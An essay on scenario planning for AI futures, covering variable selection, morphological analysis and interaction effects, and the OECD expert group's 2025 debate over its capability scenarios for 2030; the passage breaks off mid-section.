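# Scenario analysis for AI futures: which variables to hold fixed and which to vary

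## How a scenario exercise chooses its variables

Scenario analysis is a way to plan for a future that nobody can predict well. Planners describe a few ways events might turn out, then ask how a policy or an investment would fare under each. Military staffs, oil companies and climate researchers have used it for decades. More recently, governments and research groups have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), where people with the same training and the same data often reach very different conclusions about what is coming.

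The writer of a scenario set must decide which features of the future will vary between scenarios, which will stay fixed, and which to leave out. For AI, this decision tends to center on capability, meaning what the systems can do. Scenarios that differ only in capability are easy to compare, but together they can read as stages of a single upward trend, with society and policy missing. Adding adoption, geopolitics and governance brings the set closer to the situation a minister faces, but any two scenarios may then differ in so many ways that a reader can't tell which difference mattered.

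### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a structured description of one plausible future. Planners use it to test plans and usually don't assign it a probability. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* says of its scenarios, "They are not predictions." A forecast states what will happen, or how likely it is, in a form that someone can later score. Suppose an analyst gives a 40 percent chance that a treaty limiting the training of AI models will be in force by the end of 2029. In 2030 anyone can check whether it was, and over many such forecasts the analyst builds up a record. An author might put the same treaty in a scenario, without claiming that it is likely, so that a ministry can find out what it would need to have ready.

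*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on generating scenarios by computer, collects the usual tests for scenarios from the planning literature. A scenario should be plausible (meaning only that it could happen), internally consistent, relevant to the decision at hand, and a challenge to what the organisation already expects. The set should also be differentiated, with scenarios that differ in structure and are not just variations on one base case.

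Pierre Wack, drawing on a decade of running business-environment planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, argued in *Scenarios* (1985) that forecasts are dangerous because they are so often right. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will resemble today, and it usually does, until a shift makes a whole strategy obsolete. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1 percent the following year, but it shrank by 1.8 percent. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual from the UK Government Office for Science, describes a similar problem with forecasting models. An analyst can vary one assumption, such as economic growth, to get high, medium and low cases, but the model still contains a single view of how the system works and becomes less reliable as the system changes.

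In practice, scenarios and forecasts overlap. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, reviewed 59 papers using a standard division into predictive scenarios (what will happen), explorative ones (what can happen) and normative ones (how to reach a target), so some authors use "scenario" for something close to a forecast. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, want planners to use forecasts as inputs to scenarios, much as defence staffs prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They also ask for conditional forecasts, such as how the expected date of some capability would change under a different level of investment or a different diplomatic policy. A conditional forecast partly combines the two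 methods, since the forecaster sets some variables by assumption, as a scenario author would, and makes a scoreable claim about the rest.

The French government, RAND and the US military took up scenario planning in the 1950s, according to *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), and Shell brought it into business in the 1970s. Wack first tried it at Shell's French subsidiary, then developed it for the whole group with a colleague, Edward Newland. One family of their 1972 scenarios placed an oil supply disruption in 1975, and the real one came in autumn 1973. That near miss made the method famous, perhaps for the wrong reason, since Shell-style planning "has never really been about predicting the future" (Harvard Business Review, 2013). Wack admitted that the 1972 scenarios had little effect at first,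 with no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acting on them in the months after the presentations. Shell's scenario work still has influence, and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, lists a recent Shell energy study among the models for its own AI scenarios.

### Four things to do with a variable

A variable is a feature of the future that could take different values, such as the pace of capability gains or the degree of international cooperation. An author can hold it fixed, vary it, derive it from other variables, or leave it unstated.

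Holding a variable fixed means giving it the same value in every scenario. The best reason to do so is that events have already settled the value. Wack called such features predetermined elements and gave the example of a heavy monsoon on the upper Ganges. Once the rain has fallen, the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that. A weaker reason is to keep the work manageable. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that the current trajectory of investment and improvement in AI will persist. They state this assumption and list what could disrupt the trajectory (a technical plateau, tighter credit, a public backlash), so readers who doubt it know where to object, but they do not develop the stagnation case.

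Varying a variable means deliberately giving it different values in different scenarios. To choose which ones to vary, planners look for critical uncertainties, which are variables they judge both highly important and highly uncertain. In the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, revised in June 2026, these include whether AI will remain controllable and how far nations will cooperate on it. In a review of AI scenario methods, the research group Convergence Analysis points out that the sorting depends on who is planning, because one actor may be able to change something that another has to take as given. A small software company, for example, has to accept the chip export controls that a trade ministry chooses.

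A derived variable takes whatever value the author assumes must follow from the others. Someone who supposes that AI systems can do most office work, and concludes that those jobs disappear, has derived unemployment from capability. This leaves one fewer variable to set, but it relies on an often undefended theory of how the two connect. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that a careless derivation treats as one: a capability exists in some laboratory, organisations deploy it, and society measurably changes. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. An author could therefore reasonably assume a gap of months or of decades between capability and adoption, and one who derives adoption without stating a rule has still assumed some gap.

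When a scenario doesn't mention a variable, the reader still has to imagine some value for it, and the easiest one to imagine is today's. Shell's 1965 planning system looked six years ahead at everything from the oil well to the petrol station, and according to Wack, its designers built it, without noticing, for a world of "more of the same". A team can also leave out variables earlier, when it chooses its question. GO-Science gives the example of a project on the future of the car, whose members are likely to miss changes in how people travel by other means. Such omissions are hard to dispute because there is no sentence to disagree with. Barnett and colleagues quote an earlier scholar's remark that scenarios are "always selective and political", and the selection is hardest to see in what an author leaves unstated.

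Shell's first full round of scenarios combined the treatments. One scenario continued existing trends. In a second, oil-producing governments tripled their tax take. In a third, economic growth halved, and in a fourth, coal and nuclear power displaced oil. In all four, Shell assumed that the producers' tax take would rise when a price agreement came up for renegotiation in 1975. Shell varied the size of the rise but held its occurrence and date fixed. The scenarios were internally consistent and covered a wide range, but Shell's top managers could not use them.

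Wack's remedy was to research what could not happen. His team examined each exporting country's reserves and its ability to spend oil income. No country had plenty of both, so none had both the oil and the motive to keep pumping as fast as consumers wanted. By 1973 the planners regarded a supply disruption as predetermined and put it into all their main scenarios, varying only when it would come, how high prices would go and how governments would react. They fixed this variable because of what they had learned about it, whereas an author who fixes a variable to save time has no such evidence.

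### How fast the combinations multiply

Scenario exercises need to fix some variables because the number of possible scenarios grows quickly with the number of variables. If a scenario is one choice of value for every variable, then *n* variables with *k* possible values each give *kⁿ* scenarios. Two variables with two values each give four scenarios, and ten variables with five values each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625. Reading that many at one minute each, without stopping, would take about eighteen and a half years. Reducing all ten variables to two values each still leaves 1,024 scenarios.

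The number of possible scenarios is the product of the number of values each variable can take. Convergence Analysis works through two published cases. Hua and Belfield, studying how well EU competition law would hold up as AI develops, chose a handful of variables that combine into 486 scenarios. Kilian and colleagues, studying risks from advanced AI, used 14 variables with 47 values in total, which combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. Convergence Analysis estimates that people can reason through all the combinations by hand for at most around four to six variables. Even a few scenarios can take too much work to describe in detail. In the 1970 French trial, Wack had only four scenarios, based on two uncertainties (whether France would liberalise its oil market and whether natural gas would be plentiful), and found that writing each one up in the detail of a normal Shell plan would almost quadruple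 the work.

Hua and Belfield avoided analysing every combination of variables by assessing the law against each variable separately. Convergence Analysis objects that this hides the effects of combinations, and gives an example. Most people worried about AI would prefer artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most cognitive work, to arrive in twenty years rather than five. They would also prefer that making it safe turns out to be easy. But if safety is easy, an early arrival might be good news, so they shouldn't necessarily still want the longer wait. Examining timing alone would miss that the preference about timing depends on how hard safety is.

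### Striking out the impossible

Morphological analysis, which the astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed as a general method, keeps the combinations and gets rid of the impossible ones. The analyst lists the possible values of several variables, forms every combination and strikes out those judged inconsistent. Here is an invented example with three variables:

| Capability gains to 2030 | Strongest models | International relations |
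| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | Free to download | Open rivalry |
| Continue steadily | Sold as a service | Shared safety testing |
| Accelerate | Held in secret by states | Enforced worldwide halt on stronger models |

Three variables with three values each make 27 combinations. The analyst checks the values in pairs and strikes pairs that don't fit together. An enforced halt on stronger models contradicts both accelerating and steady gains, and striking each of those pairs removes three combinations, one for each value of the remaining variable. A halt also looks unworkable if anyone can download the strongest models and keep training them. Striking that pair removes only one more combination, because the other two that contain it are already gone. Finally, states that hold their best models in secret seem unlikely to share safety testing, and striking that pair removes another three. The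 four struck pairs remove ten combinations in total, leaving 17.

Those four judgements don't all rest on the same kind of grounds. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, sorts the grounds for striking a pair into logical, empirical and normative. In a Swedish study of bomb shelters, one variable allowed shelters "only" in the largest cities while another promised everybody the same quality of shelter, which is a logical contradiction. An empirical strike depends on what we know of the world, as when a disaster planner rules out preventing earthquakes. A normative strike removes what somebody thinks ought not to happen. In the invented example, the halt logically contradicts further gains, but the claim about secretive states is an empirical guess, and not a very safe one. Two governments might share test results because each fears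 what the other is hiding, in which case the analyst has deleted three futures that a foreign ministry would want to consider.

The pairwise check saves no work in an example this small, because there are 27 pairs to judge and only 27 combinations. It does save work in larger ones. For *n* variables with *k* values each, the number of pairs is *n*(*n* − 1)/2 × *k*², so the ten variables with five values need 1,125 judgements instead of nearly ten million. Ritchey's later overview, *General Morphological Analysis* (2022), reports that the check typically shrinks a field by 90 or even 99 percent.

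If ruling out incompatible pairs of values leaves one percent of 9,765,625 possible scenarios, more than 97,000 remain, so somebody has to choose among them on other grounds. Kilian and colleagues surveyed experts and used a computer to find four scenarios that captured clusters in the answers. Convergence Analysis cautions that such scenarios are only as predictive as the experts' forecasts, which reintroduces the forecasting that the method was meant to avoid. Ruling out a pair also records that two values can't coexist, but not which one prevents the other. And as Abdelwahed and colleagues note, the method produces an end state without the events leading to it, so the scenario's author must still supply them. The UK government and CFG both used versions of the method for their AI scenarios.

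### What a reader can learn from comparing two scenarios

A set of scenarios is comparable if a reader can trace a difference in outcome to a known difference in assumptions. Suppose a set has three variables with two values each, and a modeller knows how many serious AI incidents a year each combination would produce. The numbers below are invented.

| Capability | Governance | Rivalry between states | Incidents a year |
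| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate | Strong | Mild | 10 |
| High | Strong | Mild | 20 |
| Moderate | Weak | Mild | 15 |
| Moderate | Strong | Intense | 14 |
| High | Weak | Mild | 45 |
| High | Strong | Intense | 30 |
| Moderate | Weak | Intense | 22 |
| High | Weak | Intense | 70 |

Suppose an author publishes only two of the eight worlds, the calm one in the top row and the dangerous one in the bottom row. They differ in all three variables, and the gap between them is 60 incidents. Starting from the calm world, high capability alone adds 10, weak governance alone adds 5 and intense rivalry alone adds 4, for a total of 19. The other 41 come from interactions, the extra incidents that appear when variables change together. High capability and weak governance would give 25 incidents if their effects added up, but the table has 45, so that pair contributes 20 more. By the same calculation,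 capability with rivalry contributes 6 and governance with rivalry contributes 3. The remaining 12 appear only when all three change at once.

The gap of 60 is the sum of seven quantities, and a reader with only two scenarios can't recover them from that one number. Changing the variables one at a time doesn't help, because the effect attributed to each depends on the order. If capability changes first, it seems to add 10 incidents. If it changes last, after governance has weakened and rivalry has sharpened, the count rises from 22 to 70 and capability seems to add 48. A reader who already believes that capability is the whole problem will therefore find support in the two published scenarios, and so will one who blames weak governance.

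A more careful author might publish four scenarios: the calm world and three others that each change one variable. Comparing each of the three with the calm world then shows the effect of that variable alone. But a reader who adds up the three effects to estimate incidents in the dangerous world will get 29, while the table has 70.

Holding a variable fixed causes a related problem. Suppose an author fixes governance as strong and rivalry as mild, varies only capability, and reports that high capability adds 10 incidents a year. The finding is correct for that world. With weak governance and mild rivalry, the same rise in capability adds 30 incidents, taking the count from 15 to 45. With weak governance and intense rivalry, it adds 48. A reader in a country with a different kind of governance may apply the figure of 10 there without noticing that it assumes strong governance. Fixing a variable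 is harmless only when it doesn't interact with the ones that vary, and an author who fixed it from the start can't use the scenarios to check whether it does.

The author would have to publish all eight scenarios to recover all seven quantities. Wack later thought that the six scenarios in Shell's 1972 set were "far too many". So even three variables with two values each require more scenarios than an experienced practitioner thought an audience could use, and real AI exercises begin with many more variables.

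Some practitioners would reject changing one variable at a time. Futurescreening (2015), summarising a study of Wack's private papers, reports his view that scenarios are not sensitivity analysis, because in the real world a single variable never moves alone. The requirement that scenarios in a set be differentiated also counts against this approach, since scenarios that differ in only one respect are close to being variations on a base case. This is a good objection to presenting such scenarios as likely futures, since it would be strange for a leap in AI capability to leave relations between the great powers unchanged. The objection is weaker when the scenarios are used to isolate the effect of one variable, much as an engineer loads one beam at a time without expecting the building to be loaded that way.

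Giving up comparability also has drawbacks, as corporate climate scenarios show. Chermack and colleagues describe a study of scenarios published by 24 large Australian companies, which used such different temperature projections, datasets and parameters that investors had difficulty comparing the companies. According to the study, this also left room for companies to choose scenarios that made them look good. One proposed compromise, staged scoping, is to settle a few capability scenarios first and add social and political variables in later rounds. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* offers its four scenarios as a baseline for that sort of later analysis.

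### Three ways for a capability story to be linear

Critics often call scenario sets built on capability "linear", a word they use for three different complaints. In a linear capability narrative, AI futures differ only in how far capability has risen along one scale, and everything else follows from that level.

A single scale for all abilities may be flawed because it can only rank a system as more or less advanced. Sarma and colleagues allow that capability may stay jagged, with systems exceptional in some domains and poor in others.

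Or the author may assume that capability determines social effects, so that knowing what the systems can do is enough to predict what happens to jobs, schools and armies. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, connects this approach with technological determinism, which in its strong form holds that technology develops by its own logic and dictates social change.

The remaining complaint is that society never influences AI development in these scenarios. Jedlička finds that two well-known scenarios of gradual harm from AI include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that slows the harm, as if people would watch it happen without organising against it.

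An author can avoid one of these mistakes and still make another. For example, a team might carefully score coding, robotics and persuasion on separate scales, but then infer job losses directly from each score.

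## The OECD expert group's dispute over scope in March 2025

In 2023 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries, set up its Expert Group on AI Futures to advise governments. At an online meeting on 17 March 2025, the group's co-chairs asked members to comment on a plan for scenarios of AI capability. Several members thought the plan left out much of what would shape the future. Others thought the scenarios would be useful only if the group strictly limited their scope.

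Three people chair the group: Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics; and Michael Schönstein, a digital policy official in the German Chancellery. By June 2024 it had more than 65 members. According to the group's concept note (OECD, 2023), its meetings normally follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The published summaries therefore name the presenters but attribute most of the discussion to "some experts" or "several experts". Outsiders can't tell how many critics there were in March, or whether company staff and academics took opposite sides.

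### Two years of work on governance

The group's first meeting, in July 2023, brought together 54 experts from at least 21 countries. According to the OECD (2023), some wanted plausible technical trajectories that governments could test regulations against. Members already differed over method, with some valuing scenario planning and others also wanting to explore particular stories, such as a recovery in scientific productivity.

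The OECD then surveyed members on 131 items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 policy solutions. Members scored each item from 0 to 10 on its importance for governments and on its actionability, meaning how much a group of like-minded countries could do about it. In September 2023, OECD staff took the top fifth of items by importance, kept those in the top half for actionability, and drew up lists of desirable and undesirable futures. The desirable list had controls on high-risk models, international cooperation, widely shared benefits and limits on concentrated power, while the undesirable list had benefits limited to a select few and a race to the bottom on safety.

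Staff planned to turn these lists into scenarios for an exercise that November, but neither list included a level of AI capability. Some members pointed out that the survey had covered AI's impact much more than its speed, even though a society can respond better to gradual change. Others wanted the group to consider adoption separately and to state its assumptions about how well people and institutions adapt.

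By the end of its first year, the group had considered more than 100 possible benefits, risks and policy priorities. The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, published in November 2024, discusses ten priority benefits and ten priority risks. The group's scenarios were also a key input to a meeting of the OECD's Global Strategy Group on 15 and 16 October 2024, where OECD members and other participants discussed the future of global AI governance (OECD, 2024).

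That meeting used four scenarios, which the OECD (2024) based mainly on two dimensions: how far the global governance system prioritised safety and responsibility, and how far it prioritised inclusion and access. The ideal scenario achieved both and the worst achieved neither. In each of the other two, the system pursued one at the expense of the other.

A reader can compare neighbouring scenarios in this set and see which priority changed. Good or bad outcomes followed from governance, much as they follow from technology in a linear capability narrative. But capability wasn't one of the two dimensions, so the dimensions alone can't show whether the same institutions would cope as well with a system that outperforms its regulators as with a better chatbot.

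The group turned to AI capabilities at its meeting on 14 November 2024. According to the OECD, the discussion settled on two areas of work: scenarios of how AI capabilities might evolve, and scenarios of how AI might affect particular sectors and topics, such as healthcare, education and energy. The second set could build on the first. One expert argued that the group must understand the technology first, because any prediction of its effects depends on that understanding. Another wanted the group to explore unusual social changes, such as bots routinely mediating between people.

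### The design on the table

Schönstein's design for March had four scenarios for 2035, in which capabilities plateau or advance incrementally, substantially or transformatively. The group would describe each scenario along three dimensions: how well AI systems perform specific tasks, how wide a range of tasks they can handle, and continual learning, meaning that a system keeps acquiring knowledge and skills after its release. It would then gather evidence for and against each scenario, judge how likely each was relative to the others, and work out the policy implications.

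The OECD reports that most participants liked the approach and agreed that the four levels covered the plausible range. They also asked for every scenario to be treated in the same systematic way, so that comparisons would be meaningful.

If each of the three dimensions could independently take any of four levels, there would be 64 possible capability profiles. The design had all three rise together, which left only four. The 60 it excluded include systems that excel at specific tasks but learn nothing after release, and systems that can attempt almost anything but do most of it badly.

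### The objection that the scenarios were linear

Several experts said the scope was quite limited and the scenarios followed a "largely linear" progression of rising capability. They wanted the scenarios to cover social, geopolitical, economic and governance factors as well. Their examples were AI systems' value alignment (roughly, whether a system pursues what people intend), reliability and agency, how centralised the leading models are, how widely people adopt AI, and what kind of governance is in place.

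Of these variables, alignment, reliability and agency would fit into a purely technical exercise because they are properties of AI systems. Suppose two systems are equally good at reading scans, but one flags the cases it is unsure of and the other makes confident mistakes. A hospital could use them in very different ways, and a capability scenario could describe that difference without mentioning politics. Centralisation, adoption and governance would not fit, because they concern who controls the systems, who uses them and who makes the rules.

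At a meeting in June 2024, a member had suggested one way to make a technical set of scenarios less linear. The OECD summary describes the proposal as "mediocre futures", in which a few capabilities advance dramatically and everything else stays the same. For example, language models might improve greatly but still present falsehoods as fact. The aim was to isolate the effects of specific changes. Such a set would be narrow, but its scenarios would differ in kind and not only in how far AI had advanced.

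Other participants in March raised the more practical problem that it would be hard to draw policy lessons without considering the context in which people develop and use AI. In the scenario of substantial advance, for example, the same capability could call for different policies. If three companies keep the strongest models on their own servers, a government can license and inspect those companies. If anyone can download the models, licensing is much less effective, and the government may do better to spend its money on protecting hospitals and power grids from misuse. This was a serious problem for the March design, which promised policy implications for every scenario but would have left readers to supply the context themselves.

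But this argument holds only if context changes which policy is best, and sometimes it doesn't. A government with nobody able to test advanced models would want to hire testers in either of those worlds. Scenarios that vary only capability can support a conclusion like that.

The critics' list would also be hard to use as it stands. It contains at least six variables, and giving six variables only two values each would turn the four capability levels into 256 scenarios (4 × 2⁶). The published summary doesn't rank the variables, so the group would still have had to decide which mattered most.

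### The case for a bounded set

Some experts wanted the group to limit its variables deliberately, because they thought AI scenarios had to be bounded to be rigorous and comparable. The earlier example of eight invented worlds supports their point about comparability. Limits also help with rigour, because a small team can check claims about a few variables against evidence but would struggle to check claims about the whole of society.

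This argument supports using few variables but doesn't establish which ones. The governance scenarios of October 2024 were also bounded, and they didn't vary capability. To justify a set built on capability, its supporters also need something like the claim from November that the technology comes first. That claim is partly right, because an AI system can't replace radiologists before it can read scans. But capability also depends on investment, electricity and government permission, so the influence runs both ways.

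The March participants encountered this problem when they noted that a plateau would probably mean a collapse of investment in AI relative to current levels. Anyone writing that scenario has to decide whether the fall in investment caused the plateau or resulted from it. A finance ministry would want to know, because it might be able to do something about a plateau caused by falling investment. In its eventual report, the OECD lists regulation, adoption, public opinion and geopolitics among the influences on AI progress, and refers readers to its 2024 governance work for more detail.

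Limiting a set of scenarios to capability doesn't guarantee that they can be compared either. Task performance, generality and continual learning might all change between a scenario of incremental advance and one of substantial advance. If a policy worked in one scenario and failed in the other, a reader couldn't tell which of the three changes was responsible. Participants also asked how the group would distinguish incremental from substantial advances.

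### Capability first, context later

The meeting produced a proposal meant to satisfy both sides. The group would start with a limited set of technical capability scenarios. For practical reasons, these could leave out how widely people deploy the systems, in what settings, and who has access to them. Later work could add other variables, including the contexts in which people develop and deploy these capabilities. This is the earliest clear case in the group's published discussions of a plan to set the scope in stages.

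The November plan already put capability scenarios first and sector studies second. But those studies would have explored how different capabilities affect a sector, which makes it easy to treat the effects as derived variables. Under the March proposal, a later team can vary the context itself, so adoption could be fast in one scenario and slow in another at the same level of capability.

Suppose a team takes the scenario of substantial advance into a second round and adds two variables: whether the strongest models are free to download or available only through a few companies, and whether adoption is slow or fast.

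| Capability (held fixed) | Access to the strongest models | Adoption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Substantial advance | A few companies | Slow |
| Substantial advance | A few companies | Fast |
| Substantial advance | Free to download | Slow |
| Substantial advance | Free to download | Fast |

If the two slow-adoption versions turn out differently, the team can attribute the difference to access. Repeating this for all four capability levels would produce 16 scenarios, far more than the six that Wack considered too many at Shell. The team could instead take only two capability levels into the second round and write eight scenarios.

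Staging works less well when the context affects capability. If the second round introduces strict international limits on training AI models, a transformative advance may no longer be possible by the target date. The team then has to drop that combination or rewrite the first-round scenario. The proposal allows for such revisions by including the contexts in which people develop AI, but it contains no procedure for making them.

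It also sets no date for the later work. Until somebody does that work, ministries have only the capability scenarios, and they may take the omission of deployment as a judgement that it matters less. Participants also stressed the need to address policy and governance across the scenarios, but a first round without deployment or access provides little basis for doing so.

### Frontier models, dates and definitions

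Some participants suggested narrowing the first round further, to the capabilities of frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. They argued that the limits of what AI can do may be easier to predict and assess than its deployment or its effects on society, which involve additional uncertainties. The comparison seems right, because a forecast of how many accountants will use AI in 2030 depends on everything that affects the technology, as well as on prices, professional rules and accountants' habits. But the frontier may still be hard to predict, and the experts whom the OECD later consulted for its report had little confidence that they could predict it.

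The restriction also leaves out models that matter to many users. In November, experts had included smaller and more efficient models among the developments worth exploring. A cheap model that runs on a laptop may matter more to a school, or to a criminal, than the strongest model in a company's data centre. In discussing the plateau scenario, participants in March expected capabilities to spread along a series of S-curves, with slow uptake, then rapid growth, then a levelling off. Society could therefore go on changing for years after frontier models had stopped improving, and a scenario limited to those models would miss these changes.

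Participants also questioned the choice of 2035. They said that AI could advance extremely quickly and that policymakers would benefit from knowing what might be possible by 2030. They agreed that considering several dates, such as 2027, 2030 and 2035, would be useful. This would help separate how far capability rises from how fast it rises. With a single date, a reader can't distinguish steady progress over ten years from a rapid rise to the same level by 2027 followed by a plateau, even though the rapid rise would leave governments much less time to prepare. Using several dates takes more writing, since four scenarios at three dates need twelve descriptions. The published report uses only 2030.

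Experts wanted precise definitions of performance, tasks and capabilities, because systems at any of the four levels could combine many different abilities, and their effects would depend on which ones. One expert asked whether task performance should include robotics. Another suggested measuring how quickly a system completes a task. The group also heard a recommendation to choose capabilities by domain, such as education, construction or media. That would make the scenarios more concrete, but it would bring some of the social context back in, since what AI can do in construction depends on how building sites work.

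Continual learning drew the most doubt of any dimension. Participants noted that developers could achieve many of the same effects by updating their models regularly. For a user who only wants current knowledge, a model updated every month may be almost as good as one that learns every day. The difference is larger for a regulator, because an inspector who tests a model before release can rely on the result until the next update, whereas a system that keeps learning may have changed by the following week.

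Participants suggested agency, autonomy or long-horizon planning as a more relevant third dimension. This would have addressed part of the complaint about linearity, since agency was one of the variables critics had found missing. But agency is hard to define. Later in the same meeting, Rossi presented a separate project on agentic AI, a loose term for systems that can use tools and act with some independence. Members questioned how agency differs from autonomy, and one doubted that agentic AI was a coherent category. Long-horizon planning is easier to measure. An evaluator can record how long a skilled person needs for a task, then check whether an AI system can complete it. The published report uses such task lengths to extrapolate recent trends to 2030.

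## The OECD's four capability scenarios for 2030 and the problem of uneven progress

The OECD published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* in February 2026. Staff had interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, including Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, and the expert group that had argued over scope a year earlier reviewed the proposed scenarios. The final set is largely as bounded as some members of that group had wanted. The scenarios differ only in the capability of the most advanced AI systems, describe those systems at a single date, mid-2030, and use evidence available up to October 2025.

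In the first scenario, Progress Stalls, the best models of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025, though companies have built better products around them. In Progress Slows, AI systems can do well-defined computer work that would take a person hours or days, but people still set the tasks and check important decisions. In Progress Continues, AI systems can complete many professional tasks that would take a person about a month, as long as the work is entirely digital. In Progress Accelerates, AI systems match or surpass people at most or all cognitive work, while robots mostly still lag. Each scenario has a historical analogue. For Progress Stalls, it is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

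The OECD assigns no probabilities to its scenarios. When its staff asked the specialists what they expected, their answers fitted the Progress Slows and Progress Continues scenarios, although all nine thought a wide range of outcomes plausible.

Most of the uncertainty the OECD discusses is technical. Developers have more than quadrupled the computing power behind frontier models each year since 2010, and could probably continue until about 2030, when electricity supply would start to limit them. It is unclear whether the extra computing power will keep producing useful abilities, or whether training on problems with checkable answers, which has worked well for mathematics and code, will improve other kinds of reasoning. Evidence on whether AI speeds up AI development was mixed in October 2025. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company, coding assistants increased the rate at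 which developers finished tasks by 26 percent. In another trial, experienced developers worked about 20 percent more slowly with AI but believed it had made them faster.

### Nine scales from 1 to 5

To describe capability, the OECD uses nine indicators that it had developed for comparing AI with human abilities. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes how a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts built them over five years. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving information with Google Search. Level 5 means reproducing every aspect of the human ability. These are the scores for the starting point and for each scenario in 2030:

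| Ability | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
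| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Metacognition here means a system's ability to monitor its own reasoning and judge how confident to be. Robotic intelligence means acting independently in a natural environment, which draws on all the other abilities.

The scores are less exact than they look. Tests for language and vision go back decades, but few exist for social interaction or creativity, so experts filled the gaps with judgement. Some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. *General capability* (Gregory Lewis, 2026) argues that AI capability has no interval scale. On an interval scale, each unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. If Lewis is right, nobody can tell whether a rise from 2 to 3 in vision is as large as a rise from 4 to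 5 in language, and an average of the nine scores would mean very little.

The scores also describe AI in general, not any one system. According to the OECD, they cover language models, robots and older rule-based programs, and record the best reliable performance among them. The 3 for language and the 2 for physical manipulation may therefore belong to different systems.

The starting scores are also out of date. Experts finalised them in November 2024, but the scenarios treat them as the position in 2025. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in between. The Progress Stalls scenario assumes roughly no change from 2025, but its scores are based on 2024 systems.

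### One free variable

In its four main scenarios, the OECD assumes that the relative rates of progress on different abilities "remain roughly in line with their current trends". If language has been improving faster than robotics, it continues to do so whether overall AI progress speeds up or slows down. Under this assumption, all nine variables depend on one, the overall pace of progress.

If none of the nine abilities gets worse, there are 82,944 possible profiles for 2030, and the OECD's main scenarios use four of them. Five of the abilities start at level 2 and could each end at any of four levels. The other four start at level 3 and could each end at any of three, which gives 4⁵ × 3⁴ profiles.

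Those four scenarios also fall into a strict order. No score drops from left to right in the table, so a reader can rank the scenarios from least to most advanced without deciding whether, say, creativity matters more than vision. Critics in the expert group had complained of a single line of rising capability, and the main scenarios do form one, although the capabilities don't all rise equally. Problem solving and social interaction both start at 2, but in Progress Continues problem solving reaches 4 and social interaction reaches 3.

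The assumption is a reasonable default, since a small team can at least measure recent rates. But if abilities keep improving at very different rates, the gaps between them should widen. According to OECD figures, the length of task that AI can complete was doubling every 2.5 months for science questions and every 20 months for autonomous driving. At those rates, it would double 22 times for science questions and fewer than three times for driving over the 56 months from October 2025 to June 2030. The nine indicators can't show a gap like that, because they stop at human level. In the Progress Accelerates scenario, fast-improving abilities reach 5 and stay there while slower ones catch up, so a system that had become far better than people at some things would look more even than the systems of 2024.

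### Jagged capability

An AI model has jagged capability when it does well on some tasks but poorly on others that people would find similar or easier. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (November 2025), Helen Toner argues that this unevenness may last. Toner cites models from 2024 that answered about half the questions on a PhD-level science test but had trouble saying whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. In another example, the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office. Claude set prices and chatted with customers, but it passed up $100 for drinks that cost $15 and sold metal cubes at a loss.

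Toner gives several reasons to expect progress to remain uneven. Developers can train a model intensively when a computer can check the answers, as with code, but they have no comparable signal for business strategy or planning a child's summer. A programmer can paste a whole code base into a model, but a university finance officer can't paste in everything their job depends on, such as knowing which guidance is out of date and whom to phone about an exception. Some users, such as armies, face opponents who try to make the AI fail, while scientists usually don't. Physical work is also harder for AI than cognitive work, and many jobs that seem purely cognitive rely on hands-on experience.

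Others expect the gaps to close once AI can do AI research, because it could then work on its own weaknesses. Toner accepts that they may be right. The OECD's Progress Accelerates scenario is similar, since AI coding assistants help drive its progress and all seven non-physical abilities reach human level. The disagreement is about how much skill at writing code and running experiments helps improve abilities that are hard to test. If it helps a lot, the unevenness is temporary and a single line is a fair approximation, but if it helps only a little, coding could advance quickly for years while social skills barely improve.

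The coming years could be eventful even if progress is jagged. Toner thinks jaggedness makes the range of possible futures much wider, because abilities could arrive in many different orders, and the order affects who gains power and who loses out. Suppose useful office agents arrive in 2027 and useful robots in 2030, or the other way round. The 2030 scores could be identical, but accountants would have three years less than warehouse workers to retrain in the first case and three years more in the second.

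### What the eight variants change

The OECD knew that its assumption about relative rates might fail, so it added two variants to each main scenario:

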